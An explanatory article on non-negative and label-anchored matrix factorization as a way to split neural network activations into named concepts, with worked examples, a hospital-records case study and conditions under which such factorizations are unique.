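# Anchored non-negative factorization of neural network activations

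## Splitting activations into additive parts

Anchored non-negative factorization splits a table of numbers into parts that add up to the whole, and uses easily obtained labels to tie each part to a concept named in advance. Researchers developed it for medical records, in which no entry can be negative. A neural network's activations also form a table, which records how strongly each unit responded to each input. Splitting that table into parts is one way to find out what the network represents.

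### The activation matrix and its factors

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units that each output one number per input, called the unit's activation. Recording one layer's activations over many inputs gives an activation matrix, X, with one row per unit and one column per sample. In a language model, a sample is usually a token, which is a word or part of one. In an image model, it may be a whole image or a region. Many image models run the same detectors at every position, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer of such a model as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the detector. Flattening the cube turns each position into a column of X.

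A factorization approximates this matrix by the product of two others, X ≈ BA. Each column of B is a concept direction, a pattern across the units. Each entry of A is a coefficient, which gives the amount of one concept direction in one sample. A concept direction and its row of coefficients together make a factor. For a single sample x and k factors, the formula reads

x ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

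so every sample is a weighted sum of the same k patterns. The analyst chooses k. The word "concept" is only a hope at this stage, since nothing in the formula guarantees that a pattern means anything to a person.

Suppose a layer has three units, and the samples are four regions cut from photographs of dogs:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
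| Unit 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The concept directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) reproduce this table exactly. We may suppose that the first stands for fur and the second for a snout. The fur coefficients of the four samples are 1, 2, 1 and 3, and the snout coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Sample 1 is a patch of flank, with fur but no snout. Sample 2 is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3), and sample 4 is 3 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (6, 5, 6). The factorization saves no space in this example, since it replaces twelve numbers with fourteen. With hundreds of units and many thousands of samples, a factorization with only a few directions needs far fewer numbers than the full table.

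### Why forbidding subtraction tends to give parts

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires that X, B and A have no negative entries. Principal component analysis, by contrast, gives the smallest squared error for a given k but allows negative entries in both directions and coefficients. It may then represent a sample as three times one pattern minus two times another. When patterns cancel in this way, it is hard to say what each one represents.

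Because factors can only add, a zero in the data limits which directions a sample can use. Unit 3 outputs 0 for sample 1, so every direction with a positive coefficient in sample 1 must have a zero at unit 3. For the same reason, a direction for the whole dog, including the snout, is useless for describing a patch of flank. The factorization therefore favours smaller patterns that can occur together or separately.

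Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, trace the method to analytical chemistry and remote sensing in the 1990s. They credit its fame to Lee and Seung's 1999 article in *Nature*, which applied NMF to photographs of faces and obtained noses, ears and eyes as the columns of B. Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 13,232 face images with 49 factors, and again the columns were recognisable parts of faces. Non-negativity tends to produce parts but does not guarantee them. Faces in a photograph collection have their eyes in roughly the same place, but objects seen from very different angles do not line up, so non-negativity alone may not find their parts.

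Many layers also output negative numbers, which rules out NMF in its plain form. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, defined a weaker version, semi-NMF, in which only the coefficients must be non-negative:

| Factorization | X | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition (which underlies principal component analysis) | either sign | either sign | either sign |
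| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | either sign | either sign | non-negative |

Semi-NMF came from work on clustering. The k-means algorithm sorts samples into k groups and represents each sample by the average of its group. This is equivalent to a factorization in which B holds the averages and each column of A has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF lets those coefficients be any non-negative number, so a sample can belong to several groups at once and to different degrees. A concept is still either absent from a sample or present in a positive amount.

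With this change, the argument from zeros no longer holds, because parts can cancel each other. If fur raises a unit by 1 and a snout lowers it by 1, a region with both leaves that unit at 0. On an example with five rows and seven columns, Ding and colleagues measured an error of 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.27940 for the unrestricted decomposition. They took this to mean that semi-NMF provides interpretability without losing accuracy. The small difference also means that the rule on signs hardly restricted the fit in this example.

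The algorithm alternates between updating B and updating A. It first holds A fixed and sets B to the ordinary least-squares solution, B = XAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. It then holds B fixed and multiplies each coefficient in A by a non-negative number, so no coefficient can change sign. Ding and colleagues proved that the error never rises. This does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best possible factorization, and different starting points may lead to different results.

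### Factorizing a trained network

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied NMF to pretrained image classifiers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already done this with GoogLeNet in March of that year, though Collins and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had proposed it before. The earlier work factored each image separately, producing a new set of groups each time. Collins and colleagues stacked the activations of many images into one matrix, so that a single factor could pick out the same part in every image.

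Both could use plain NMF because the layers they studied end in a rectifier, the function max(x, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero.

Mapping each row of coefficients back onto the image positions gives a heat map of where its factor is present. In photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Using two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, using three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The factorization used no labels for body parts. It also split images of the pyramids and the Taj Mahal into sensible parts, although the network had not learned to recognise either as a class.

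The measured results were decent. One test checked whether a box drawn around the heat map matched the main object of a photograph. After a step that sharpened the maps, the method succeeded on 43.5% of images on average, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. That test used a single factor, so it measures how well the method locates objects and provides almost no evidence about whether activations split into parts. Results on parts were mixed. With the same sharpening, the factor for a cow's head overlapped the true region better than a supervised method did (45% against 42%), but the factor for a horse's head did much worse (31% against 47%).

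Collins and colleagues named the factors after computing them. For cows and horses, they looked at the heat maps of five images out of about 140 and wrote down what each factor seemed to be. For other classes, they used hand-drawn outlines of parts and named a factor after any part that its heat map covered more than half of. Of the three factors for photographs of motorbikes, two were named "wheel". The heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom, but the list of part names had no separate words for these.

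### Unique is one thing, correctly named another

A set of factors may not be unique, so another run on the same data can give a different set. Even if a factor is unique, it may have no name or the wrong one.

The dog regions show the first problem. We can keep the fur direction (2, 1, 0) but replace the snout direction with (2, 2, 3), the sum of the old two. If the fur factor has coefficients 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the new factor has 0, 1, 1 and 2, all four samples are the same as before and every number is still non-negative. Sample 4, for example, is 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (2, 2, 3) = (6, 5, 6). In these four samples a snout never appears without at least as much fur, so we can't tell from the data whether the second factor is "snout" or "snout with fur around it".

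For any invertible matrix Q, the product (BQ)(Q⁻¹A) equals BA. Non-negativity excludes every Q that would make an entry of BQ or Q⁻¹A negative. In favourable data, the only Q left are those that reorder or rescale the factors, and Fu and colleagues then call the factorization identifiable. They argue that identifiability is what makes NMF interpretable, because if a particular set of factors generated the data, an explanation of the data has to recover that set.

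Most of the evidence on how often this goes wrong in neural networks comes from a different tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that computes a list of coefficients, most of them zero, from each activation vector, and a decoder that adds up learned directions in those amounts. The decoder's directions correspond to B and the coefficients to A. The coefficients are usually non-negative and the directions can have entries of either sign, so an SAE has the sign pattern of semi-NMF. Unlike semi-NMF, an SAE has more features than the layer has units, often several times as many, and allows only a few to be active in any one sample. Its encoder also handles a new input in a single pass, without a new optimisation.

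Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. For a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, two runs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a layer of the much smaller GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second study used a looser rule for what counts as a match and a smaller dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

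Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that did not recur across runs together spanned nearly the same region of activation space in every run. The dog example shows this on a small scale. Both factorizations of that table use the same plane, but they differ in which two directions they use within it.

The factorization X ≈ BA produces features without names, so they are usually named afterward from the samples that activate them most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the standard method for image models, which is to run a collection of images through the network, keep those that activate the feature most, and ask a second model to describe what they have in common. The procedure for text is much the same, and another language model then scores the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active.

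A high score for a feature's description does not guarantee that the feature will activate on new text that fits the description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 but which did not activate on new text written to activate them, though the way the new passages began may explain three of these failures. Barez and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A feature that appears to mean "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Looking only at a feature's strongest examples does not reveal such failures.

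The scores also vary with the examples used to compute them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features with different random draws of examples. By most of their measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another.

Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more runs had better-scoring descriptions on average. But one feature, described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 despite having no real counterpart in the other run. A convincing name therefore doesn't prove that the data determine the feature uniquely. A stable feature, in turn, may not have a word that fits it exactly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which differ slightly in droop, length and surroundings.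 The name "floppy ear" is true of each but leaves out these differences.

Anchored factorization starts with the names instead. It uses weak labels, which are easy to collect but sometimes wrong, to indicate whether a concept is present in a sample. These labels act as anchors that reserve one factor for each concept. Are such labels enough to determine a single set of features for a network's activations and name each one correctly? And how well do the arguments for non-negativity hold in layers whose outputs take both signs or are mostly zero?

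## How labels tie each factor to a named concept

In a factorization, labels can rule a concept out of a sample, set its coefficient directly, or add a penalty when the fit does not match them. Prior knowledge can also mark a unit as responding to only one concept. These anchors need different information and fail in different ways when that information is poor.

### Ruling a concept out

A support constraint sets a coefficient to zero wherever the labels mark the concept as absent. The analyst writes the labels as a table L, with one row per factor and one column per sample. A 1 means that the concept may be present, and a 0 means that it may not. The factorization then minimises

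‖X − B(L ∘ A)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and ∘ multiplies matching entries of two tables. A 0 in L deletes a coefficient, while a 1 leaves it free to take any non-negative value, including zero.

MacMillan and Wilson (2017), in *Topic Supervised Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, applied this formula to documents, with words in place of units and topics in place of concepts. They labelled some documents and let the rest contain any topic. On 8,294 news articles and 15,320 medical abstracts, with labels for only 10–20% of the documents, the factors matched the true topics better than those of plain NMF.

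If a label rules out a snout in sample 1 of the dog regions from the previous section, that region contains only fur, so the fur direction must be a multiple of its column, (2, 1, 0). The label also determines which factor gets which name. But it doesn't determine the snout direction, because either (0, 1, 3) or (2, 2, 3) could have a coefficient of zero in sample 1. A fifth region with a snout and no fur would determine the snout direction, just as sample 1 determines the fur direction.

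Support constraints depend on 0 labels being correct. If a concept is present but labeled 0, the constraint removes it, and other factors have to account for it. Labeling an absent concept 1 does limited harm, since its coefficient can still fall to zero.

### Supplying the coefficients

If the analyst already knows how much of each concept every sample contains, only B remains to be found. These amounts form a table S, and B is chosen to minimise ‖X − BS‖². If the entries of B may be positive or negative, this is the least-squares step of semi-NMF, done once with S in place of A. The solution is unique unless one row of S is a linear combination of the others. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) fill S with similarity scores between image regions and written concept names, but they also require B to be non-negative.

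Fixing the coefficients can give a unique but wrong solution when the labels record only presence. Suppose the labels for the dog regions are 1 for fur in all four samples and 1 for a snout in samples 2, 3 and 4. Using these labels as coefficients gives the correct fur direction, (2, 1, 0), but the snout direction comes out as (2, 7/3, 4), which is the fur direction plus 4/3 of the true snout direction. This happens because the regions with a snout have, on average, twice as much fur as the region without one, and the least-squares fit includes the extra fur in the snout direction. Fixed coefficients therefore need correct amounts, whereas a support constraint can use the same yes-or-no labels and let the fit estimate the amounts from the data.

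### Units that respond to one concept

Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2015), in *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis*, place the anchor on the features instead of the samples. They define an anchor as an observed variable that depends on one hidden factor and, given that factor, is independent of all the others. In a factorization, this corresponds to a row of B with a single non-zero entry. If unit i is an anchor for factor k, then

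xᵢⱼ = bᵢₖ aₖⱼ for every sample j

so the unit's outputs are the coefficients themselves, up to scale. In the dog table, unit 1 outputs 2, 4, 2 and 6, which is twice the fur coefficient each time. Unit 3 outputs 0, 3, 3 and 6, three times the snout coefficient. An analyst who knew in advance that unit 1 responds only to fur could reject the direction (2, 2, 3) at once, because it has a 2 at that unit.

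Halpern and colleagues tested the idea on emergency-room records and on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. A physician chose the anchors for 23 medical conditions. For 50 programming topics, the anchor was the topic's name in a question's title. Their variables are yes-or-no, so the model isn't a sum of patterns, although the logarithm of the probability that a word is missing is a sum over the conditions present. The method first estimates how often conditions occur together from how often their anchors do, correcting for each anchor's error rate. It then links the conditions to the remaining words.

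The anchors mattered throughout the fit, not only at the start. Halpern and colleagues took a finished model and kept adjusting it without the anchors to make the data more probable. Its predictions of the topics and conditions got worse. The factor for "headache" had begun with words from a headache examination, such as "nausea". After a few steps, it no longer matched its name and stood for long passages listing things the patient did not have.

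In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to nonlinear models. They proved that if every factor has at least two anchor features that depend on it in the same way, unlimited data determine each factor up to a possibly nonlinear change of scale. Under further assumptions, the analyst does not need to know which features are the anchors. They caution that their model does not suit raw images, because a given pixel has no consistent meaning across images. Network units avoid this problem because each unit applies the same computation to every input. But the analyst would still need, for each concept, units that respond only to that concept.

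### Penalties instead of rules

Semi-supervised NMF adds the labels to the quantity being minimised, so that the fit can overrule them at a price:

‖X − BA‖² + λ‖M ∘ (Y − RA)‖²

Here Y holds the labels, with one row per concept. M contains zeros for samples without labels, so they add nothing to the penalty. R is another non-negative table, fitted along with A and B, that predicts the labels from the coefficients. λ sets how much weight the labels get.

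Haddock, Kassab and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised NMF Models for Topic Modeling in Learning Tasks*, point out that this amounts to a single factorization with the label rows stacked beneath the data rows, so each label acts as one more unit. They also show that if the errors in both tables follow a normal distribution, λ in the most likely solution is the ratio of the noise in the data to the noise in the labels, which means less reliable labels should count for less.

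This tolerance of wrong labels weakens the link between each factor and its name. Because R is fitted, a label can depend on several factors, and a factor can contribute to several labels. Replacing R with the identity matrix would restore the one-to-one match and pull each coefficient directly toward its label. If λ is also very large and every sample has a label, this becomes the fixed-coefficient case.

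A similar penalty can act on the directions. Vendrow, Haddock and colleagues (2020), in *On a Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, let the user supply a few "seed" words for each topic and minimise

‖X − BA‖² + λ‖Y − BR‖

where each column of Y now marks the seed words of one topic. Afterwards, R shows which factor has formed around which seed.

The method needed very little supervision. Vendrow and colleagues took 1,000 messages from ten internet discussion groups, asked for four topics and gave one seed word for each of three. The seed "space" produced a topic that also contained "nasa", "shuttle" and "orbit". Its coefficients ranked a message from the space group above one from another group 83% of the time. A competing method with the same single seed did so 31% of the time, but with eight seeds and ten topics it reached 95%, against 89% for the anchored method. Not all the topics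 were clean, and the ten leading words of the "medical" topic included "prejudices" and "graduates".

Plain NMF mostly found one topic per politician in tweets by candidates in the 2016 US election. Adding the seed words "economy" and "obamacare" made two of the eight topics form around those issues instead. *Guided Semi-Supervised Non-negative Matrix Factorization on Legal Documents* (2022) combines seed words with document labels.

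### The method for hospital records

Joshi, Gunasekar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifiable Phenotyping using Constrained Non–Negative Matrix Factorization*, combined support constraints with a limit on the size of each direction. They wanted to describe each of 30 conditions, such as diabetes, liver disease and depression, with a short list of clinical terms. Their data came from about 17,000 adults who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Each entry of X was the number of times one of about 3,600 terms appeared in a patient's notes from the first 48 hours.

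The labels came from the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index, which a program computes from the diagnosis codes in a hospital's administrative records, so nobody had to read the notes. The index covers only the conditions a patient has other than the main reason for admission.

The model adds one term to the usual factorization:

X ≈ BA + u1ᵀ

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones, so that every patient receives the same bias vector u. It is there to absorb terms such as "pain" and "temperature", which are common in the notes whatever the patient's condition.

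Joshi and colleagues measured the error with the I-divergence. If x is an observed count and y the model's value for it, each entry of the table contributes

x log(x/y) − x + y

This is zero when the two agree, and minimising the total is equivalent to assuming the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The same error adds more to the total when the count is small. Predicting 1 when the true count is 3 adds about 1.30, whereas predicting 101 when it is 103 adds about 0.02. The squared error is 4 in both cases. The logarithm requires non-negative data, so this part of the method cannot handle activations that take both signs.

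The coefficients lie between 0 and 1, and Joshi and colleagues interpret them as the patient's risk of each condition. A patient's coefficient is zero for every condition missing from the codes. The formula also requires a positive coefficient for every condition in the codes, but limiting coefficients to between 0 and 1 cannot enforce this because it allows zero.

Each concept direction has non-negative entries that add up to a fixed total (a scaled simplex constraint), which tends to produce short lists of terms. To bring a direction back to its total, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every entry and replaces any negative result with zero. With a total of 0.4, for example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0). A smaller total removes more terms. The limit on the coefficients is necessary because the algorithm could otherwise shrink a direction to meet its total and enlarge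 the coefficients to compensate.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold B and u fixed, and find the coefficients that minimise the I-divergence while obeying the labels and staying between 0 and 1.
2. Hold A fixed, and find the directions and bias vector that minimise the I-divergence while each direction keeps its total.

Each step is a convex problem, meaning it has no false minima, but the combined problem is not convex. Joshi and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm from five random starting points and kept the best result. They tried totals from 0.1 to 1 and chose 0.4, which gave the shortest lists that still left at least five terms for every condition.

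### What the clinicians found

Two clinicians rated the top 15 terms for each condition on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), without knowing which method had produced them. Both rated nearly half of the 30 lists good or better. Joshi and colleagues also ran the factorization with the same support constraints but no limit on the directions, and this version produced hardly any clinically relevant lists. The leading terms for three conditions show the difference:

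| Condition | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Psychoses | schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, overdose, schizoaffective disorder, paranoia | pain, pneumothorax, agitated, edema, atelectasis |
| Chronic lung disease | COPD, asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary, emphysema, bronchitis | pain, edema, COPD, chest pain, pneumothorax |
| Hypertension | ESRD, CRI, CKD, chronic renal insufficiency, chronic renal failure | HTN, pain, intraventricular hemorrhage, pulmonary edema, hypoxia |

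In the hypertension row, HTN means hypertension and the other abbreviations stand for forms of chronic kidney disease. The labels assigned a factor to each condition, but the sparsity limit made the factors recognisable. Without that limit, the lists fill with terms that could describe almost any patient in intensive care, even though the bias vector was meant to absorb them.

Two clinicians compared the methods on 30 conditions, giving 60 comparisons between any two methods. The version with the limit won 44 against the version without it and lost 1. It had a modest advantage over separate classifiers, each trained to predict one condition from the notes, winning 20 comparisons, losing 6 and tying the rest. These classifiers use the same labels in a much simpler way.

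A further test used the 30 coefficients to predict which patients would die within 30 days. For new patients, the algorithm computed the coefficients from the notes, without labels. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.52 without it. Predictions from the separate classifiers scored 0.66, and those from the full set of terms scored 0.72. The coefficients therefore carried some medical information, but predicting deaths accurately would not show that any factor had the right name.

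Joshi and colleagues call their factors "identifiable" because each one belongs to a condition chosen in advance. They do not prove that the factorization has only one solution, and they leave the conditions for uniqueness to later work.

### Hypertension and kidney disease

The terms in the hypertension factor described a different illness. None of the 15 terms mentions high blood pressure, and one of the clinicians called the list "a fairly good description of renal disease", a complication of hypertension. According to the labels, over 93% of the patients with hypertension also had renal failure.

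Hypertension rarely appeared without renal failure, so the labels did little to keep kidney terms out of the hypertension direction. Sparsity may have made the result worse, because "HTN" was the top term without the sparsity limit but was missing from the shorter list. The other methods also received poor ratings for hypertension, which suggests that the overlap in the labels contributed more to the problem than the factorization did.

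The codes may be partly responsible. Most people with high blood pressure do not have kidney failure, so a figure of 93% suggests that the codes recorded hypertension mainly in patients with kidney disease. Studies of other patients show that such codes are often missing. *Approaches to ascertaining comorbidity information* found that only 42% of the patients with hypertension in their case notes, as read by clinicians, also had it in the administrative data. *Comprehensive review of ICD-9 code accuracies to measure multimorbidity in administrative data* cites a study in which the codes captured 65% of hypertension cases and half of the patients without a code had the condition.

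Other conditions show the same pattern. *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10* covers 29 conditions of the Elixhauser index and found that codes in data from 2003 identified a median of 41.6% of the cases recorded in patients' charts. False positives are much rarer. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a review of 280 studies, found that codes were typically correct for 90% to 99.6% of the people without a condition.

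These errors are the kind that harm a support constraint, because it relies on absent codes being correct. If a patient has hypertension but no code for it, the constraint sets the hypertension coefficient to zero. Another factor or the bias vector then has to account for the word "hypertension" in that patient's notes. With enough such patients, the factor reserved for hypertension would lose its most obvious term.

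### Weak labels on a network's activations

*Interpretability of Automatic Infectious Disease Classification Analysis with Concept Discovery* (Sizikova, Vendrow and colleagues, 2022) is an early attempt to use weak labels on a neural network. Its method, NMFx, adds the label penalty of semi-supervised NMF to the factorization that Collins and colleagues had applied to image classifiers. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one of the networks in the paper, has 512 detectors at each of 14 × 14 positions, so each image supplies 196 columns of X, all with non-negative entries.

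The labels described whole images, and NMFx copied them to every position, so in a photograph labelled "cow", the patches of grass and sky were labelled "cow" too. A support constraint would have avoided this error, because labels of absence remain correct when copied. If an image contains no cow, none of its regions contains one.

Sizikova and colleagues tested how labels affect the factors, using photographs of cows, cats, dogs, birds, cars, aeroplanes and bicycles. They set the number of factors to two and labelled the same images in different ways. When the labels separated animals from vehicles, the heat maps shifted toward that division. When the labels separated flying things from the rest, the heat maps grouped birds with aeroplanes and cows with bicycles. The evidence is heat maps judged by eye, with no measure of how well they matched the labels.

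The labels clearly steered the factors, since the same network produced a factor for animals or one for flying things depending on which the analysts asked for. But neither result shows that the network itself groups things that way. A factor for flying things could be the sum of separate detectors for birds and aeroplanes.

Labels made less difference in the medical applications for which Sizikova and colleagues designed the method. They factorized the activations of networks trained to recognise tuberculosis in chest X-rays and monkeypox in photographs of skin. Without labels, the factors already covered plausible areas, such as the upper lungs, where tuberculosis is most common. Adding labels did not consistently change the results.

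## When a non-negative factorization has only one solution

Without labels, only the data and the non-negativity constraint can determine the factors. As the first section explained, every invertible matrix Q turns a factorization BA into another with the same product, (BQ)(Q⁻¹A). The constraint excludes only some of these alternatives, and how many remain depends on the data.

### Rivals that stay non-negative

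The dog table has another factorization, with (2, 2, 3) in place of the snout direction (0, 1, 3). It comes from the Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying B by Q adds the fur direction to the snout direction, and multiplying A by Q⁻¹ subtracts the snout coefficients from the fur coefficients. Adding only a fraction t of the fur direction also works, so (2t, 1 + t, 3) is a valid second direction for every t from 0 to 1. The fur direction is fixed up to scale, because unit 3 outputs 0 for sample 1, and among the patterns that the two directions can form, only multiples of (2, 1, 0) have a zero for unit 3.

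The same step works for any two concepts if the second never occurs without the first. Let c be the smallest ratio of the first coefficient to the second among samples that contain the second concept. Subtracting c times the second row of coefficients from the first row, and adding c times the first direction to the second direction, leaves the product unchanged and makes nothing negative. So if every dog in the data also activates a direction for "animal", plain NMF can fit the data equally well with a direction for "dog" or one for "dog plus some animal".

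The argument also applies to units. If one direction raises every unit that another raises, we can subtract a little of the second direction from the first. For a unique solution, each concept must therefore be absent from some samples that contain the other, and each direction must be zero at some unit that the other raises. So plain NMF can be unique only if both B and A contain zeros, as Fu and colleagues point out.

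### A cone around the data

Each sample can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, in a space with one axis per unit. Since the coefficients can't be negative, all the arrows lie inside a cone whose edges are the concept directions. The directions can't have negative entries either, so this cone must fit inside the region where every unit's output is zero or more. A factorization is therefore a cone that fits between the data and the edge of that region, and the less room there is between them, the fewer cones fit.

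Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, gives an example with exactly two solutions. Written as an activation matrix, it is:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Unit 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both of these sets of three directions reproduce it exactly:

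| Directions | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = (0, 0, 1, 1), q = (0, 1, 1, 0), r = (2, 1, 0, 1) | 2p + 2q | 2r | 2p + r | 2q + r |
| s = (1, 0, 0, 1), t = (1, 1, 0, 0), u = (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2u | 2s + 2t | 2s + u | 2t + u |

The two sets have no direction in common. With the first set, sample 2 contains a single concept and sample 1 is a mixture of two. With the second set, this is reversed. Every direction and every row of coefficients contains a zero, so although zeros are necessary for uniqueness, they don't guarantee it.

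With three factors, a flat slice through the cone is a triangle, and the region where all four units are non-negative becomes a square. Samples 1 and 2 lie at the midpoints of the square's left and right sides, and samples 3 and 4 lie on the vertical line through its centre, a quarter and three quarters of the way up. A factorization is a triangle that stays inside the square and covers all four points. To reach the midpoint of a side, the triangle must have either a corner there or an edge along that side. It can't have edges along both the left and right sides, since no triangle has two parallel edges. It can't have corners at both midpoints either, because the line between them would be an edge and the triangle would miss one of the two central points. So it has a corner at one midpoint and an edge on the opposite side, and it covers the central points only if that edge is the whole side.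 This leaves two triangles, which are mirror images.

### Samples and units with a single concept

The oldest condition that guarantees uniqueness is separability, which Donoho and Stodden introduced in 2003. It requires every factor to have a sample that contains only that factor. Fu and colleagues note that researchers in remote sensing had already relied on the same idea, because some pixels in a satellite image show only one material. Separability can also apply to units, in which case every factor needs a unit that responds to it alone. These are the anchor units of the previous section, except that nobody has to know in advance which units they are.

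If there are pure samples, the concept directions are already among the columns of X, and the task is to find them. One common algorithm first divides each sample by its total. It then picks the longest sample, subtracts from each of the others its component along that sample, and repeats with the remainders until it has picked k samples. A mixed sample is always shorter than the longest pure one, so the first pick is always pure. Suppose the dog table had a fifth region, (0, 1, 3), with a snout and no fur. After scaling, the five regions have lengths of about 0.75, 0.58, 0.59, 0.58 and 0.79. The algorithm picks region five and then region one, which gives the correct snout and fur directions. Fu and colleagues warn that an early mistake carries over into every later pick.

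Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) proved in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that if a separable factorization exists, an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the table's size and the number of factors. They also gave a version that tolerates some noise.

A separable factorization is not necessarily unique. In the original four-region dog table, the directions (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 3) are separable by samples, since sample 1 is a multiple of the first and sample 3 is a multiple of the second. The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) are separable by units, since unit 1 responds only to the first and unit 3 only to the second. Looking for pure samples therefore gives a different second factor from looking for pure units. Donoho and Stodden avoided this by adding a requirement on B to the one on the samples. Each direction must have a zero, and the zeros must fall at different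 units. The direction (2, 2, 3) fails because it has no zero. With the fifth region added, both requirements hold and the factorization is unique.

For a network's activations, separability by samples would require at least one nearly pure sample for every concept. This is easier to imagine for images, where a region may show little besides sky, than for text, where a token's activation probably has to carry the word's identity, its grammatical role and something about the subject of the text. Separability by units would require a unit reserved for each concept. An analyst could test separability by samples fairly easily, by selecting k samples with the algorithm and measuring how well non-negative mixtures of them reproduce the rest. A large error would be evidence against separability at that k, but a small error would be weaker evidence for it, because the dog table passes this test with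 (2, 2, 3).

### Mixtures that are spread widely enough

A weaker condition allows every sample to be a mixture, as long as the mixtures vary enough. Take three factors and consider only the proportions of the three concepts in each sample. The possible mixtures fill a triangle. Its corners are pure samples and its sides are mixtures of two concepts. The largest circle that fits inside touches each side at its midpoint. The coefficients are *sufficiently scattered* if the region spanned by the samples contains this circle and has room to spare everywhere except at those three midpoints. For k factors, the circle becomes the cone of all vectors x with

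x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Separability is the extreme case, in which the samples span the whole triangle.

Six samples can satisfy the condition even if none is pure. This happens, for example, when one sample contains each pair of concepts in the proportion 3:1 and another contains the pair in the proportion 1:3. With proportions of 2:1 and 1:2, the condition just fails. The six samples then form a regular hexagon around the circle, and the original triangle turned upside down fits around the hexagon as well as the original does.

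Plain NMF has a unique solution if both the rows of coefficients in A and the directions in B are sufficiently scattered. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on random tables in which k − 1 zeros per factor were enough to satisfy this condition with very high probability. With 50 factors, each concept would have to be absent from only 49 samples. But these experiments placed the zeros at random, whereas concepts in real data occur together in systematic ways. If snouts always appear with fur, adding more photographs of dogs will not supply the missing samples, which are those with a snout but no fur.

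Testing the condition on a given factorization is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A heuristic search can find a violation but can't prove there is none. The test would still be useful because it applies to factors an algorithm has already found. If these factors reproduce the data exactly and both B and A pass, no other non-negative factorization exists. But the theorem assumes an exact fit, and a layer's activations would fit only approximately.

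### Choosing the tightest cone

If many cones fit around the data, a further rule can select one of them. Minimum volume selects the tightest, by minimising

det(BᵀB)

subject to X = BA, with non-negative coefficients and a fixed total for each row of A. The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the concept directions. The fixed totals are needed because the box could otherwise shrink while the coefficients grew to compensate.

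Fu and colleagues report a proof that this rule recovers the true factors if the coefficients are sufficiently scattered and no direction is a linear combination of the others. The proof does not require B to contain zeros, and it allows the directions to have negative entries, which will matter for layers with both positive and negative outputs.

In the four-region dog table, minimizing volume gives a single answer, but it isn't the one we started from. If each row of coefficients adds up to 1, the directions for fur and snout become (14, 7, 0) and (0, 4, 12), which span a parallelogram of area 196. The version with (2, 2, 3) has directions (6, 3, 0) and (8, 8, 12), which span an area of only 84. Minimizing volume therefore gives "snout with fur around it", which is wrong if the true direction is (0, 1, 3). The theorem does not apply because the coefficients are not sufficiently scattered,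 but an analyst could not tell this from the output.

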